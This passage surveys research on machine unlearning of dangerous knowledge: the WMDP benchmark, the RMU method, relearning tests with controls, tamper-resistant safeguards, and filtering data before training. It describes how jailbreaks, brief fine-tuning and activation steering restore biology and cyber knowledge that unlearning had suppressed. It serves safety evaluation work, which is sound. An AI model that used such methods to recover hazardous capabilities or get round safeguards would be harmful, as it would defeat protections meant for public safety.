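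Triantafillou and colleagues also count removing dangerous knowledge as a form of unlearning. If a developer collects documents about a toxin, other texts in the training data will contain the same information, just as the undiscovered photos carried the same mark as the known ones. They argue that membership inference is therefore the wrong test, because a model could show no sign of having trained on the collected documents and still have learned their content from other texts.

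The developer also knows less than the researchers in these experiments, who knew α because they had planted the bad data. Nobody has a count of all the passages that taught a language model about toxins. Researchers often can't inspect the training data of the language models they work with, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget set may not have been in the training data at all.

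SSD could remove the rule that a white mark means "aeroplane" when given only a tenth of the examples, but this is weak evidence that a method could do the same for a whole subject. Nothing else in the model depends on that rule, whereas knowledge of toxins overlaps with ordinary chemistry. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues expect a similar difference in language models, where developers have fairly simple ways to stop a model memorising exact passages during training but concepts are much harder to keep out.

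Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition of unlearning that covers only behaviours that come from an identifiable part of the training data. They give edge detection, the ability to pick out the outlines of objects, as an example that may fall outside it, because a model could learn it from almost any collection of pictures. Such a general capability may have no natural S_full, and without one there is no retrained model to compare against. They leave removing such capabilities out of scope and say that it may need a different definition.

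## Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

Researchers who study dangerous knowledge in language models have cited both papers, usually in a single clause. Barez and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote both papers, cite the confusion-test paper in their call for adversarial evaluations, in which a tester tries to extract the removed knowledge from the model. They cite the corrective-unlearning study as evidence that unlearning can help remove the effects of poisoned data. That reading is more hopeful than most of the study's results support.

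Outside that group, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) cite the test paper in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* as one of six studies that take an adversarial approach. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) cite it in *From Dormant to Deleted* as one of eight on unlearning in image classifiers. Deeb and Roger (2024) ask a very similar question about language models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* but cite neither paper. The work on language models looks more like a second discovery of the same problem than a continuation of the two papers.

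### The WMDP benchmark

Goel and Kumaraguru have a more direct tie to safety work, as co-authors of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of four-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, with 3,668 questions according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Experts wrote questions about knowledge that is close to dangerous or leads up to it, then removed the sensitive ones. The team kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private to check that the public ones were a fair stand-in. Two language models scored about the same on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

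Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues argue for unlearning because a successful jailbreak gains the user nothing if the model no longer has the knowledge. They had in mind companies that run a model on their own computers and let customers use or fine-tune it over the internet. Such a company could unlearn the dangerous material after a customer fine-tunes the model and before it answers anyone.

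Their method, which later papers call RMU, trains the model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activity, while ordinary text still does. It updates only three layers. The forget set consists of related papers and documents rather than the test questions, so the method has to generalise from a sample, as in corrective unlearning with a low α. The team cite Goel and colleagues on how difficult this is, and write that their own method overcomes the difficulty.

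These results are for Zephyr-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| RMU (first version) | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |

RMU sharply lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer-security questions, a drop that is hard to see in the overall average. These questions cover introductory material that the team would have liked to keep. The team didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage. For subjects with legitimate uses, they suggested that companies give the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers.

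They also reported that the knowledge was hard to get back. Linear probes scored only slightly above guessing. An automated search for jailbreak prompts quickly succeeded on a larger model before unlearning but failed afterwards, though they tried it on only two questions.

Researchers still use WMDP to test new methods, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) tested RMU and two variants on four open models about the size of Zephyr and found that all three methods worked poorly on two of them.

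### Relearning needs a control

If an unlearned model regains its score after further training on the forgotten subject, the training may have taught it the subject again. The confusion-test paper objected that relearning time depends on the training settings, and Deeb and Roger add that it means little without a baseline. Fast recovery is evidence of retained knowledge only if a model that never had the knowledge learns the subject more slowly under the same training.

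Siddiqui and colleagues could make that comparison because they worked with small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. Their forget set was 500 unusual photos of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. They needed unusual photos because a retrained model gets nearly all ordinary aeroplanes right, so forgetting ordinary photos would have had almost no measurable effect. The retrained model classified about half of the unusual photos correctly. Models unlearned with SCRUB or random labels did too, so by this measure both methods appeared to have worked.

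They then trained all the models a little further on the retain set alone. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, while the unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. None of them had seen a forgotten photo during this training, and the retrained model's score shows that they couldn't have learned the answers from the retain set, so the information must have survived in the unlearned models' weights.

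A control can also show that a recovery is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tested whether a removed class could be restored to an image classifier without real pictures. They could restore the class after several unlearning methods, but only some of the unlearned models were easier to restore than a model retrained without the class. For the others, general features learned from other pictures may explain the recovery, as they did for the linear probes of Gao and colleagues.

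### Facts that return in language models

Because retraining a large language model for every test would be far too expensive, researchers can instead train the unlearned model on material that doesn't contain the forgotten answers and see whether the answers return.

Łucki and colleagues used Zephyr-7B to compare RMU with NPO, a general-purpose method that trains a model away from unwanted answers, and with ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

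| Protection | Score with protection | Score after brief training on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

With more harmless text, all three models recovered fully. RMU, the method designed for dangerous knowledge, was the easiest to reverse. The researchers also brought the RMU model back to 64.7% by altering its internal activity as it ran. This left its weights unchanged, so they must have held the knowledge all along.

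Linear probes had failed to find the knowledge RMU targeted, so a probe can miss knowledge that is still there. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that may explain this. It attributes much of RMU's effect to noise that the model adds to its own activity when it detects hazardous text, and that noise would hide the knowledge from a probe without removing it.

These recoveries require access to the model's weights, and RMU was designed on the assumption that attackers would not have it. The results matter most for models that anyone can download, and to some extent for models that companies let customers fine-tune.

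Deeb and Roger began with a definition of what removing a fact would mean. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer were 1949 and the training texts reflected that, the weights after unlearning should come out no different, apart from chance. Write Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method. The condition is then

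I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This definition concerns a fact, wherever the model learned it, and not a list of training examples. It applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so they estimated it with a test. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had a model unlearn them all. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. For comparison, they gave the original model the same training. In tests of three unlearning methods on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy on facts from its initial training.

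That percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions had four possible answers and guessing is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scores 65%, an unlearned model at 88% of that scores about 57%. Guessing would account for 25 points of each score, so the unlearned model has regained about 32 of 40 points, still about 80% of the knowledge.

Their controls make the result more convincing. A model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays reached only 31.2% after the same kind of training, so the training hardly taught it the answers. They also built a model that knew the birthdays but had learned to hide them, and its score rose from 35% to 83% after the further training. So the test can distinguish hidden facts from missing ones, at least in this case.

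Two of the three methods seemed to remove birthdays that the model had learned only during fine-tuning. Their recovery rates were below 35%, and guessing would give at least 25%. Many researchers test unlearning by fine-tuning a model on invented facts and then removing them. Deeb and Roger warn that such tests may make a method look better than it would on knowledge from the initial training, which is where dangerous knowledge usually comes from.

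Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, asked what kind of harmless text brings knowledge back. Results from an earlier benchmark had suggested that text on the forgotten topic restores more than other text, but the benchmark's sets of text differed in size, so models trained longer on some than on others. With equal amounts of training, most of the advantage disappeared. In one case, meaningless filler restored about as much knowledge as text on the forgotten topic.

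In their main experiment, a Llama 2 model unlearned ten fictional authors. Further training on questions about other authors' names, phrased in the same way, brought back the forgotten names more effectively than training on other facts about the forgotten authors. This suggests that unlearning had mostly taught the model to avoid questions phrased a certain way. Rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning reduced both the recovery and the damage to the rest of the model. However, the model had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's warning applies to the rewording method too.

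### Unlearning that resists further training

Some developers want to publish a model's weights without giving users access to dangerous knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards, and reported that the safeguards survived thousands of steps of further training. But Siddiqui and colleagues later found that TAR gave image classifiers no extra resistance. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues decided not to use TAR, citing two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made language models less fluent.

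Siddiqui and colleagues made unlearning harder to reverse by moving the weights further from the original model. The methods that were easy to reverse had barely changed the weights. Adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the model on the retain set worked much better, as did training the model to move away from its old weights. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. As with the earlier tests of weight distance, a large distance does not prove that the knowledge was removed.

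Tran and Woo (2026) designed the method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* explicitly to slow relearning. It shrinks the model's weights and adds noise to them, and they report strong resistance to relearning in both classifiers and generative models. But slow relearning is weaker evidence of removal when a method aims for it, because the method may only have made the model harder to train. Deeb and Roger tested a different method with a similar purpose. When they searched a wider range of training settings, the protected model did as well on the forgotten material as the original did after fine-tuning.

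### Leaving the subject out of training

O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the data before training. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked some of them. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

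The filtered models scored low on WMDP's biology questions, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards that the team added after training. Li, Pan and colleagues had worried that users could put filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning, but doing so was slow at this scale.

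These filtered models are close to the control that the language-model experiments lacked. Each is roughly equivalent to a model retrained without a whole subject, apart from whatever the filter missed. A filtered model needs a lot of training to learn the subject, while Zephyr-7B recovered most of its score after a little training on harmless text. The comparison is loose because the models and training differed, but the gap is large enough that ordinary learning is unlikely to explain Zephyr-7B's recovery.

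Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists, and excluding another subject later requires another full training run. The models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

Distillation is a possible middle course, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. Because the new model starts from random weights and learns only from those outputs, it would not inherit knowledge that remains in the unlearned model but never appears in them, though the developer has to pay for a second training run.

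### Rebuilding what was removed

A filtered model can still read and apply the dangerous information it lacks if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found this when they put the missing knowledge into the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful text helped, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

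It is harder to test whether a model could work out the missing knowledge for itself, as in the chemistry example from Barez and colleagues. They argue that knowledge is often localised, like a particular fact, while a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge that may each be harmless. They want evaluations to check whether models can rebuild capabilities this way.

Deeb and Roger tested relearning with facts that a model can't derive from other knowledge, because otherwise they couldn't have told whether it had recovered a fact or reasoned its way to it. They note that their test therefore doesn't cover capabilities such as coding. Siddiqui and colleagues note that language models can draw inferences beyond their training data, so a correct answer doesn't always mean that unlearning failed. None of these studies measured how often models rebuild dangerous capabilities by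 reasoning, though a stronger model would presumably do so more often than the small ones they used.

Since removing data doesn't guarantee what a model will output, developers may also suppress unwanted outputs directly. But Bogen and colleagues point out that suppression can't control what people do with outputs that look harmless, and that a filter can't account for every context in which someone might use them.

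Successful removal could also make a model less safe in other ways. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities in detail, and so might fail to recognise them in new code or to avoid them in code it writes.
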